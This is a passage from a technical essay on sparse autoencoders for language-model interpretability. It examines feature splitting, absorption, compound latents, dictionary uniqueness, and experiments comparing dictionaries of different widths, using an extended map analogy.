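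SAEs that use a fixed limit on active latents per input instead of a penalty have the same bias. If the limit is one, the six-latent dictionary can rebuild the blue or the square but not both, while the nine-latent dictionary can rebuild the whole activation. *C²R* (2026) proves, for a pair of latents, that both the penalty and the limit favour splitting and absorption over separate latents when the reconstruction is equally good.

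### Compounds and missing properties

Real dictionaries have limited room, so a latent for a compound may take the place of one for a property that the dictionary lacks. In the same example, suppose λ is 0.1 and there is room for one more latent. A latent for "blue square" would lower the loss by 0.059 each time a blue square occurs. A latent for a missing property, also with a perpendicular direction of length 1, would remove an error of 1 and add a penalty of 0.1, so it would lower the loss by 0.9 each time the property occurs. The compound still gives the lower average loss if blue squares occur more than about fifteen times as often as the missing property. In ordinary text, common combinations can easily be more than fifteen times as frequent as rare concepts.

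In *Gemma Scope*, which accompanied their release of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) thought it plausible that the sparsity penalty encourages wide dictionaries to learn frequent combinations of existing features instead of, or at least in competition with, new features. Templeton and colleagues' widest dictionary is consistent with this, since it had eleven latents for San Francisco and none for about 40% of the London boroughs, but that doesn't show that the eleven were combinations.

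### Where splitting would end

With enough latents, the standard loss favours splitting until the dictionary is little more than a catalogue of the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) explains this by treating each activation as an arrow from the offset. A single latent pointing along the arrow reaches its tip with less total activity than two latents at an angle, which take a longer path. In the limit, an optimal dictionary can have one latent for every activation. It needs fewer only if some activations lie in the same direction from the offset, or so close to the offset that they aren't worth a latent.

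Dorrell also gives a condition under which adding one more latent can't help. In the notation used here, every reconstruction must be within λ/2 of its activation. The six-latent dictionary doesn't meet this condition. Because of the penalty, its best coefficients are λ/2 smaller than the ones that would give exact reconstruction. Two perpendicular errors of λ/2 combine to about 0.71λ, so adding a compound latent would help. A compound latent used alone leaves an error of exactly λ/2, which meets the condition.

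This counts against the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealized set of features. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which shares its title with the unsigned web page about coastlines, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI point out a similar problem. They write that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A map as large as the country would also be useless, but that doesn't make smaller maps less useful. Such a map would still show each house only once, whereas the infinitely wide dictionary would have the direction for blue mixed into every latent for something blue.

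Splitting can happen without meaningful compounds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, considered artificial activations that form two round clouds. A wide dictionary with random directions gets a lower loss on them than the obvious dictionary, which has one latent per cloud. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a random dictionary of 1,000 latents beat the best pair of latents at every penalty weight tested up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on a language model split a single two-valued property into ten or more latents, which were active on small, mostly separate groups of examples with no clear meaning. They acknowledge that this may not be a failure, because the property may not belong to the best sparse description of the network's states.

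These arguments concern what lowers the loss, but training may not find the lowest loss. Dorrell assumes that each activation gets its best possible description, while a real encoder has to compute one in a single step. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports on 200 SAEs trained on artificial features. Reconstruction was near-perfect, but none of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged features in the way the theory predicts. Splitting can also stop early when the data are simple. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were ever active.

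### How a general latent acquires exceptions

Colour and shape vary independently, but many properties form a hierarchy. For example, every labrador is a dog, and the word "short" always starts with S. In such cases the loss can fall without extra latents.

Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ the direction for whatever else identifies "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. If we ignore everything else about the words, the activation for "sand" is $s$ and the activation for "short" is $s + t$. The natural dictionary has one latent along $s$ and another along $t$. Both are active on "short", so the penalty is 2λ.

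Training can instead turn the "short" latent towards $(s + t)/\sqrt{2}$. That latent can then rebuild "short" without help, at a penalty of √2λ, provided that the "starts with S" latent stays silent. The encoder can ensure this by subtraction. With weights $s - t$, the "starts with S" latent has an activity of 1 on "sand" and 0 on "short":

| | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
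| "sand", either dictionary | 1 | 0 | λ |
| "short", natural dictionary | 1 | 1 | 2λ |
| "short", after absorption | 0 | √2 | √2λ |

Both words still have perfect reconstructions, and the penalty is lower. The price is that the general latent now has an exception.

This is called absorption, a term from *A is for Absorption* by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024). They prove that the penalty falls steadily as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction, so training can move toward absorption in small steps that each lower the penalty. Absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In one of their artificial examples, the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, and the general latent still responded more weakly when both were present.

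Absorption therefore differs from the colour-and-shape case because it can happen even when the dictionary has enough latents for every feature. There are two latents for two features both before and after absorption. A wider dictionary may make it worse by providing more latents for specific features, which can take over a general direction, and the absorption rates that Chanin and colleagues measured rise with width.

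"Short" is a real example from a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. One latent detects tokens that start with S fairly well but does not activate on "short", where a latent for variants of that word activates instead. To test whether the network still represented the initial S, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples. The "short" latent contained only about a fifth as much of the probe's direction as the S latent did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction.

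When they then switched off the "short" latent while the network was naming the word's first letter, the network's preference for the right letter fell sharply. If they first removed the probe's direction from the latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. So the network does represent and use the initial S on this word, and the exception comes from the dictionary, which therefore fails to be accurate at each scale.

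Dorrell derives a more general rule, that an optimal dictionary never has a latent that is active only when another one is. It therefore cannot have both a latent that responds to all base64 and one that responds to all ASCII text within base64, even if the network represents both. A single map, by contrast, can show a county and a town inside it. The rule also means that if a broad latent disappears from a wider dictionary, this is not evidence that the network lacks the broad feature.

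At least one trained dictionary satisfies the rule on text similar to its training data. Dorrell tested about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, against a mathematical condition that includes this rule. Dorrell found no violations on the kind of text used in training or on English Wikipedia, but found some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words responds to so much of French Wikipedia that it is active whenever a certain grammatical latent is. How the dictionary divides up its cases thus depends on which things occurred together in its training text.

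### The frontier between error and sparsity

If researchers train many dictionaries of one width with different values of λ and plot the error against L0, the best ones form a descending curve called the frontier. On this curve, neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse.

Widening a dictionary usually lowers this curve. In the colour-and-shape example with one active latent, going from six latents to nine reduces the error from half of the activation's squared length to zero, even though the wider dictionary captures no new property of the network. A lower curve is therefore not in itself evidence of more detail.

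Gao and colleagues measured how the frontier moves for GPT-4. They used SAEs that keep only the $k$ most active latents, and expressed the error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. For width $F$, their fitted law comes to

$$E(F, k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,F^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

The first part shrinks as the dictionary widens. The second does not depend on width, so it is a floor that extra latents cannot remove. The law gives these errors:

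| Width | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Unlimited (extrapolated) | 0.20 | 0.18 |

Making the dictionary eight times as wide therefore reduces the error about as much as allowing four times as many active latents. Gao and colleagues warn that comparing errors across widths is not entirely fair, because a wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck and can reach a low error more easily. They also used other measures, such as how well the best single latent could predict each of 61 properties, including sentiment and language. These measures generally improved with width, which suggests that at least some of the added latents were useful. They acknowledge that the list of 61 depends on what they thought a network would naturally represent.

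Their law came from a single layer, and later work found that the benefit of width varies between layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two models. The benefit depended on the shape of the set of activations, and measures of that shape predicted it better than a layer's depth did. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces. A surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell with width, and its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the greatest width. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

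Gao and colleagues suggested unstructured noise as one possible reason for the floor, and curvature is another. The widths tested so far can't show whether the remaining error levels off or keeps falling very slowly.

A defender of the map comparison could appeal to curvature. Flat sheets approximate a globe better when they are smaller and more numerous, but the extra sheets don't correspond to extra parts of the Earth. Similarly, many latents might be flat pieces of one curved feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes conditions under which this would cause an SAE to learn far fewer features than it has latents, but leaves open whether real SAEs meet those conditions.

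Mapmakers also give up detail to keep maps legible, but they follow published rules such as the one-acre minimum for woods. The SAE penalty implies one similar rule: no latent should be active when an activation is within λ/2 of the offset, because any activity would add more to the penalty than it removed from the error. But there is no published rule for predicting which properties will end up in compounds, or which words a general latent will fail to activate on.

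### Two readings of splitting

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that the finest latents come closest to the network's real units. Others think the real units are simpler properties, such as colours and shapes, and that the fine latents are combinations of these properties created by the sparsity penalty. Dorrell credits Till (2024) with arguing that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features rather than the features themselves.

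The two main observations used to argue for fine units would also hold if the latents were compounds. Latents that split from the same parent point in similar directions, and they often have different effects on the network's output. "Blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular) because both contain "blue". If the effect of a compound is the sum of the effects of its parts, the two will also affect the output differently whenever "square" and "circle" do. The three base64 latents therefore show that the network distinguishes digits from letters, but not that "digit in base64" is a single unit.

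The case for compounds rests on the arithmetic above and on evidence that many latents in wide dictionaries break down into simpler ones. But the arithmetic would favour a "blue square" latent just as much if the network did treat blue squares as a special kind of thing, as networks very probably do for some combinations. The meaning of "New York", for example, is not just the meanings of "new" and "York" combined. So the arithmetic shows that a compound latent can exist without a matching feature, but researchers still have to check in each case whether the network does anything with the combination that it does not do with the parts.

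Both accounts could be right about different latents in the same dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* takes roughly this view, arguing that larger dictionaries make room for both more relevant features and more distortions caused by sparsity.

### Merged symbols and compound latents

A defender of the map comparison can reply that mapmakers merge things too, and nobody calls the solid block that replaces a village's houses a fiction. This answers the complaint that compounds are unreal well, because blue squares exist just as the village does. The reply also applies to absorption, since someone who counts the house symbols on such a map will miss every house in the village, just as someone who relies on the "starts with S" latent will miss "short".

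But mapmakers merge houses on coarser maps because they are short of room, and a reader who wants the separate houses can turn to a more detailed map. In the colour-and-shape example, merging happens when the dictionary gets more room. The narrow dictionary contains the separate properties and the wide one contains the compounds, so a researcher who moves to the supposedly more detailed dictionary loses the separate properties.

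A map reader can also look up the block in the legend, but a compound latent has no legend entry. Someone labelling the "short" latent from its examples would see variants of one word and have no reason to add that the latent also stands for an initial S. The label "starts with S" on the other latent would not list the exceptions either.

Researchers can partly make up for this afterwards by measuring how much of a known direction each latent contains. Chanin and colleagues could do so because they had trained a probe on words whose first letters they knew. If nobody has thought to look for a property, there is no probe for it, and a latent's exceptions are much harder to notice.

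## When the best dictionary is unique, and when equally good ones differ

Compounds and exceptions are faults only if there is a right list of directions that the dictionary has missed. Whether one list is mathematically unique depends mainly on how many properties are active at once and how freely they combine.

### Planes, lines and spark

Suppose the activations fill a plane. Any two directions in the plane that don't lie along the same line can rebuild every activation exactly, if negative amounts are allowed. For example, (3, 4) is 3 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), but it is also 3.5 times (1, 1) minus 0.5 times (1, −1). The data determine the plane but not the two directions. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) give the general result that a linear autoencoder with no sparsity finds the right subspace, but any invertible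 mixture of its directions works equally well.

Sparsity can remove this freedom. A network might have one direction each for tennis, England and France. Texts about tennis in England fill one plane, and texts about tennis in France fill another. A dictionary of three latents that uses two at a time needs one pair for each plane. Any two different pairs of the three latents share a latent, which must lie in both planes. The planes meet only along the tennis direction, so the shared latent must point that way.

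Even with the right directions, an activation might have more than one description. The classical condition that excludes this uses the dictionary's spark, which is the smallest number of its directions that can add up to zero with nonzero weights. If the spark is greater than twice the number of active entries, every description is unique. If one activation had two different descriptions with $m$ active entries each, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2m$ directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark is above $2m$.

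The toy dictionary from the start, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), has a spark of 3, so descriptions with one active entry are unique, but descriptions with two may not be. The nine compounds of colour and shape have a spark of 4, because "blue square" plus "red circle" equals "blue circle" plus "red square". If a network represented two objects at once by adding their directions, nobody could tell from the activation which colour went with which shape.

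There is no known fast way to compute the spark of a large dictionary, so researchers use stricter tests that are easier to check. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) rely on one for a proof in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* The test requires every pair of directions to have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$, where $k$ is the number of active entries. With two active entries the limit is 1/3, and "blue square" and "blue circle" exceed it at 0.5. With 32 active entries the limit is about 0.016, and in a space of 4,096 dimensions nearly a third of randomly chosen pairs would exceed it. Failing this test doesn't show that descriptions are ambiguous, but it leaves real dictionaries without a proof that their descriptions are unambiguous.

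Even when the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Wang and colleagues generated data from 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, with five active at a time, where the spark condition almost certainly holds. After the best possible pairing, the latents of ordinary SAEs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 with the true directions. A variant that learns its latents in a fixed order reached 0.81, with less than a third of the reconstruction error. The ordinary SAEs had therefore found worse dictionaries than the true one, rather than equally good alternatives. In a second artificial test, the ordered variant was no more consistent than the others, so the size of the effect depends on the setting.

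### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a network does have a right list, and derive what dictionaries of different widths should then look like. Their postulate is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activation for a text $x$. The $M$ columns of $A$ are the directions of the network's basic features, called atoms, and $z(x)$ lists how strongly each atom is active. No strength is negative, and at most $K$ are above zero on any text. The directions must also meet a stricter version of the spark condition, which requires that no combination of $2K$ or fewer comes close to cancelling out.

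The uniqueness theorem applies to any other dictionary that meets the same kind of condition and describes every activation exactly. Such a dictionary needs at least $K$ active entries on some text. If it has $M$ entries and never uses more than $K$ at a time, it has the same entries as the original, possibly in a different order. If it has fewer than $M$ entries, it must use at least $2K$ of them on some text.

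Peng and colleagues illustrate the last point with someone who usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree" to save effort. To describe a tree on its own, that person needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk", and has saved nothing. The real cost is usually much worse than double. For almost every choice of atomic directions in $d$ dimensions, an exact rival with $M'$ entries, where $M'$ is greater than $d$, needs at least

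$$1 + (d-1)\,\frac{M-M'}{M}$$

active entries on some text. In 4,096 dimensions, a rival with 10% fewer entries would need at least 411.

The theorem does not apply to the example of colours and shapes, where compounds need fewer active entries than the separate properties do, because the example breaks an assumption that Peng and colleagues call richness. Richness requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together somewhere, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. In the example, blue and red never occur together, and every blue square is exactly as blue as it is square. If the strengths varied, with "blue" at 0.3 on one input and 0.9 on another while "square" stayed the same, a single "blue square" direction would fit only one of the mixtures.

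Richness is a demanding condition for real text, because 100,000 atoms with three active at a time allow about 170 trillion combinations, many of which make no sense.

Compound latents can also lower the standard sparsity penalty when strengths vary. Suppose "blue" has strength $a$ and "square" has a smaller strength $b$. Separate latents incur a penalty of $\lambda(a+b)$. Adding a "blue square" latent to represent the shared part leaves only $a-b$ for "blue", reducing the penalty to about $\lambda(a+0.41b)$. The theory excludes such a dictionary because "blue", "square" and "blue square" can cancel out, but ordinary training does not. The uniqueness theorem therefore applies only to dictionaries that meet the spark-like condition, and the sparsity penalty can favor dictionaries that violate it.

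### What a narrow dictionary recovers

Real dictionaries are probably narrower than the list of atoms, if there is one, and they don't rebuild activations exactly. For this case Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. The prevalence $p_i$ of an atom is the share of texts on which it is active. If we rank the atoms from most to least prevalent, the tail mass $T(m)$ is the total prevalence of every atom after the $m$-th. A dictionary of width $m$ recovers atom $i$ whenever

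$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on neither $m$ nor $M$. Recovery means that some latent has nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same texts.

The theorem requires the dictionary's reconstruction error to be within a constant factor of the best possible, and the dictionary must use the right number of active entries, $K$. Not every combination of atoms has to occur, but no atom may be active almost every time another is, and strengths must vary freely within each combination that does occur. The theorem assumes a limit on how many entries are active, with no sparsity penalty.

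The proof uses the same idea as the planes for tennis. If the dictionary rebuilds texts about one set of $K$ atoms well, a single set of $K$ latents must span almost the same space. The spark-like condition ensures this by forcing nearby activations to have similar descriptions, so the dictionary can't cover the space with different sets of latents that each serve a small region. The sets of latents for many combinations that all contain atom $i$ then have only one latent in common, which must match atom $i$.

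The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose that prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that the $i$-th atom has a prevalence proportional to $1/i^2$. The tail mass beyond the $m$-th atom is then proportional to about $1/m$, and the condition becomes

$$i \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

For a width of 4,096, the theorem guarantees on the order of $64/\sqrt{C}$ atoms. For a width of 131,072, which is 32 times as large, it guarantees fewer than six times as many. For exponents of 1 or less, it gives no useful guarantee.

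Nobody knows the best value of $C$. The proof's value grows steeply with $K$, and working through the steps for just two active atoms gives a number above 10¹⁹. With a value that large, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any atoms in this example will be recovered at any width that anyone has trained. The guarantee is this weak because the proof is loose, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, and SAEs in their simulations recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees. They have proved a tendency that should appear at large enough widths, but the proof doesn't indicate how large.

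The tendency still supports the map comparison. If the postulate holds, every wider dictionary keeps the common atoms that a narrower one recovered and adds rarer ones. A map series does the same when cartographers rank objects by importance and include more of them on each larger-scale sheet. Peng and colleagues also tested this prediction on trained dictionaries.

The ranking depends on the training text. A dictionary trained on medical notes would begin with different atoms from one trained on football reports, though they should share any atoms that are common in both texts. The theorem also doesn't explain all of a narrow dictionary's latents. If it guarantees that 64 of 4,096 latents are atoms, the other 4,032 could be compounds, noise or atoms that the proof doesn't cover.

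### When one atom always comes with another

A labrador is always a dog, so an atom for labradors would break the rule that no atom always occurs with another. Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for such cases. It covers families of three atoms, a parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. A wide enough dictionary then has one latent for each member of every common family. Each latent is active on nearly the same texts as its atom, but its direction may differ from the atom's.

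The directions stay open because of a simple identity. Let $a_i$ and $z_i$ be the parent's direction and strength, and $a_j$ and $z_j$ the child's. For any number $q$,

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + q z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - q a_i)$$

so the dictionary can move part of the parent's direction into or out of the child without changing the rebuilt activation. With $q=-1$ and equal strengths, the parent's latent falls silent whenever the child is active, which is exactly the absorption of "starts with S" by "short". The theorem excludes this by assuming that the child is sometimes stronger than the parent. The parent's latent would then need a negative activity, which an SAE doesn't allow. That assumption is plausible for properties that come in degrees, but less so for a yes-or-no property like a word's first letter.

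The theorem also conflicts with Dorrell's rule that an optimal dictionary never has a latent active only when another one is. Both results can be correct because they concern different training objectives. Dorrell's objective penalizes all activity, while the one in the recovery principle has no penalty as long as at most $K$ entries are active. Whether a dictionary can contain both a general latent and a specific one may therefore depend on the SAE's design.

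Peng and colleagues expect the general latent to disappear at intermediate widths and return at larger ones. Their example is a family with atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". With one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet" with a little of each animal, and it is active on all pets. With two, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent is active on every pet. With three, each atom can have its own latent. They call the mixed latents molecules, and present this part of the theory as a sketch.

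If the sketch is right, narrow and very wide dictionaries could both have accurate general latents while those of intermediate width did not. A map series doesn't behave this way, because a river important enough for a map of the whole country is also on every more detailed sheet of its valley. The third latent also might not appear. If "pet" and "dog" always have the same strength, the two mixed latents already reconstruct everything exactly, with one active entry instead of two.

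### Encoders as projections

An SAE's encoder also limits which inputs can activate a latent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common encoders differ in the set of outputs they permit. Each encoder computes one raw number per latent, then replaces this list of numbers with the nearest list in its permitted set, an operation called projection.

Suppose the raw numbers for three latents are (2, −1, 0.5). A ReLU encoder can output any list without negative numbers, so it returns (2, 0, 0.5). A TopK encoder also keeps only the $k$ largest numbers, so with $k=1$ it returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, sets any number below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With thresholds of 1, it also returns (2, 0, 0). JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with another that turns each number into 0 or 1.

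The permitted set determines the shape of the region in which a latent is active, and therefore the shape of the concepts it can isolate:

| Encoder | Where a latent is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| TopK | In a set of pyramids with their tips at one point | Those that differ in angle and all take up the same number of dimensions |

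If cold, mild and hot weather lie in that order along a straight line, a flat boundary can separate cold or hot from the others but can't isolate mild, so a ReLU dictionary of any width has no single latent for "mild". A TopK encoder is limited in a different way because it uses the same number of latents on every input, even though concepts may need different numbers of directions.

Hindupur and colleagues confirmed in artificial data and in real networks that SAEs miss concepts of the wrong shape. They designed an encoder, SpaDE, that handles both curved boundaries and concepts of different dimensions. SpaDE found concepts that the others had missed. But when Bhalla and colleagues later compared designs on one language model, SpaDE accounted for about 62% of the variation in the activations, while the standard designs accounted for at least 84%.

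These results support condition two of the map comparison only for dictionaries with the same kind of encoder. Two ReLU dictionaries of different widths share a projection in this sense. The permitted lists are longer in the wider dictionary, but each number follows the same rule, and adding a latent doesn't by itself change when the existing latents are active. The same is true of JumpReLU dictionaries if the thresholds don't change.

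The answer is less clear with TopK, because whether a latent is active depends on the values of the other latents. If a wider dictionary adds a latent with a raw number of 3 to the example above, the latent with 2 is set to zero, even though its direction and weights have not changed. Researchers also often raise $k$ as they widen a dictionary. Peng and colleagues raised it from 32 at a width of 512 to 128 at the largest widths, so the permitted set changed as well as the dictionary's size.

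Sharing an encoder rule also guarantees less for dictionaries than sharing a projection does for maps. Two maps on the same projection put a given summit in the same place, because the projection fixes where every point goes. The encoder's rule fixes only the general shape of each latent's region, and training determines where the boundary falls. For example, a "starts with S" latent can have a flat boundary at both widths but exclude "short" at only one of them.

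### Concepts that form curves

A different problem arises if some of the network's features aren't single directions. Bhalla and colleagues studied Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B using sentences that differ in one quantity, such as the temperature outside or the day of the week. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces, called manifolds, with days on a circle and years on a helix. When the team moved an activation along a curve, such as from Wednesday towards Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

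They therefore extend the postulate of single directions to a sum of points, each taken from a different manifold. They don't claim that networks actually work this way, only that the model is exact enough to reason about. An SAE can represent a manifold in three ways:

- In capture, a few latents span the flat space containing the manifold, and the same few are active everywhere on it.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own stretch, and hardly any two are active together.
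- In dilution, many latents cover overlapping stretches, with no small group that does the whole job.

A circle shows why latents can keep multiplying. Place $n$ directions at equal intervals around a circle of radius 1, and rebuild each point exactly from its two nearest neighbours. The average sparsity penalty is then

$$\lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n}$$

which is 1.273λ for 4 latents, 1.055λ for 8, 1.013λ for 16 and 1.003λ for 32. It approaches λ but never gets there, so an extra latent always helps a little. Michaud and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained ReLU SAEs with a penalty on points from a circle: the loss fell slightly as more latents, each active on fewer points, tiled it.

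A defender can fairly compare the number of latents on the circle to the length of a coast, since neither has a final value. The circle is still real, and each doubling of the number of latents gains about a quarter as much as the one before. The result depends on the penalty. With no penalty and a limit of two active latents, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart rebuild every point, and more would add nothing.

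On the circle, turning all $n$ directions by the same angle leaves the average loss unchanged, so there are infinitely many best dictionaries of the same width. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom helps explain why SAEs trained from different random starting weights learn different latents. The effect is limited for a single circle. With eight latents, a turn leaves each one at most 22.5 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.92, and researchers usually count latents as matching from about 0.7. Tiling can explain larger differences only when there are few latents for the size of the manifold, which is more likely for high-dimensional surfaces than for curves.

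Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on Llama's activations, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and mostly found dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took far more latents than it had dimensions. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active once a decade, and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, published a summary called *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* It describes one latent for cold weather and its effects at one end of the temperature curve, and another for extreme heat at the other end.

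Such latents are like the flat sheets that together approximate a globe. Each sheet covers a real stretch of ground, but its edges could have been drawn elsewhere. On this view, the defender can still claim that the dictionary describes something real, but not that each latent stands for a thing in the network.

Bhalla and colleagues found only weak agreement between the latents of different SAE designs, whether they compared directions or activity on random text. When they restricted the comparison to points on a particular manifold, they found strong agreement about its shape. This is some evidence that different dictionaries capture the same underlying structure, but it is weaker than it may seem. As they note, any SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, so the agreement may reflect only the activations and not the latents.

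Peng and colleagues reply that curves don't rule out atoms. They gave the 366 dates of the year to an embedding model, which turns a whole text into one list of numbers. They then picked twelve latents related to months from a dictionary of 131,072. The activity of these twelve, without their directions, was enough to reproduce the curve that the dates form in the original embeddings. Eight latents for colours did the same for 374 colours. A curve can therefore come from separate atoms whose activity rises and falls together. But the team chose the latents and filtered the colours after looking at the data, and tiling would also produce latents that each cover one month.

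If the calendar consists of atoms, widening the dictionary should stop adding calendar latents once each atom has one, provided that training doesn't favor latents that combine atoms. If the network instead represents the date as a position on a closed curve, an SAE with a sparsity penalty can keep dividing the year more finely as long as it has more latents to use.

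## Comparing trained dictionaries of different widths

Theory leaves open whether trained dictionaries of different widths fit together. One test is to move latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one and measure whether the reconstruction gets better or worse. Leask and colleagues call this stitching, and it is the first of two experiments in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

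### Moving latents from one dictionary to another

The team trained eight dictionaries on activations from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Each activation has 768 numbers. The narrowest dictionary has 768 latents, and each of the others is twice as wide as the one before, up to 98,304. All eight had the same penalty weight λ.

To compare two neighbouring widths, the team took each latent in the wider dictionary and found its highest cosine similarity with any latent in the narrower one. They called the latent novel if this similarity was below 0.7 and a reconstruction latent otherwise. They chose 0.7 after adding every latent from the 1,536-wide dictionary to the 768-wide one, one at a time. Latents below that similarity tended to reduce the reconstruction error, while latents above it tended to increase it because they duplicated what the narrower dictionary already supplied. For example, if an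 activation contains 3 units of some direction and both dictionaries have a latent that supplies all 3, the combined dictionary supplies 6.

Novel latents can therefore be added directly, but reconstruction latents have to replace existing ones. The team linked every pair of latents, one from each dictionary, whose similarity was above 0.7. These links divided the latents into groups, and in each group the team replaced the narrow dictionary's latents with the wide dictionary's. By adding the novel latents first and then swapping the groups, they moved in small steps from 768 latents to 12,288.

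The additions raised L0 and lowered the error. The swaps usually lowered L0, because the wider dictionary describes the same content with fewer active latents. Leask and colleagues say in the main text that the swaps lowered the error on average, but in an appendix they say the swaps generally raised it. Both could be right if swaps work better after the novel latents have been added.

One novel latent is active on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the narrow dictionary have a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The narrow dictionary's error is 0.59 higher on text where this latent is active than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the wider dictionary, so the narrow dictionary seems to lack something here. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 were novel, and adding them cut the narrow dictionary's error by almost 10%. These latents fit the map comparison well, since a larger sheet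 can also show villages that a smaller one leaves out.

The reconstruction latents fit the map comparison less well. Some come from ordinary splitting. Others match several latents from the narrower dictionary at once, as "blue square" would match both "blue" and "square". A latent that combines two perpendicular directions equally has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them, which is just above the 0.7 threshold. A match therefore does not prove that a latent has survived unchanged from one width to the next.

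### Whether a narrow dictionary is accurate at its own scale

The average error falls from 2.72 in the narrowest of the eight dictionaries to 1.14 in the widest, while the average number of active latents (L0) rises from 35.2 to 43.9. Part of the improvement comes from these extra active latents, since L0 was allowed to rise while λ stayed fixed. But L0 hardly changes beyond a width of 6,144, and the error still falls from 1.63 to 1.14, so greater width also reduces the error.

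A defender of the map comparison can argue that the narrow dictionary's larger error comes only from what it omits. Stitching partly supports this. Doubling the width from 768 to 1,536 lowered the error by 18%, and adding only the novel latents lowered it by almost 10%. So roughly half of the improvement came from content the narrow dictionary had left out, and the rest presumably came from describing more exactly what it already covered.

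Latents in narrow dictionaries can also point in the wrong direction. *Feature Hedging* (2025) reports that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features together, and that the mixing is worse in narrower dictionaries. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of equal length for "pet" and "dog", 15% of the pets it reads about are dogs, and the dictionary has one latent for both. The direction with the lowest reconstruction error then leans about 10 degrees from "pet" towards "dog". If half the pets are dogs, it leans about 32 degrees.

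This latent has been displaced for lack of room, like the road in the valley. Using it to remove "pet" from an activation would also remove some of "dog".

Some latents in narrow dictionaries are harder to defend as accurate. Peng and colleagues found one in a dictionary of 4,096 latents that was active on a list of mathematical transforms, a description of electrical transformers, and a question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons (both robots in the Transformers franchise). Their dictionary of 131,072 latents has separate latents for these subjects. A solid block on a map can still be read accurately as "buildings", but it is hard to find a similar description that fits everything the "transform" latent responds to. A narrow dictionary can thus contain accurate, displaced and muddled latents, and its average error can't be used to tell which are which.

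### Taking wide latents apart

If many latents in a wide dictionary are compounds, another SAE might be able to separate them. Leask and colleagues trained such an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions of the 49,152 latents in their dictionary instead of on activations. It has 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and rebuilds each direction from about four of them on average.

In the best-known example, the meta-SAE rebuilds a latent for Albert Einstein from meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for rugby breaks down into sport, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

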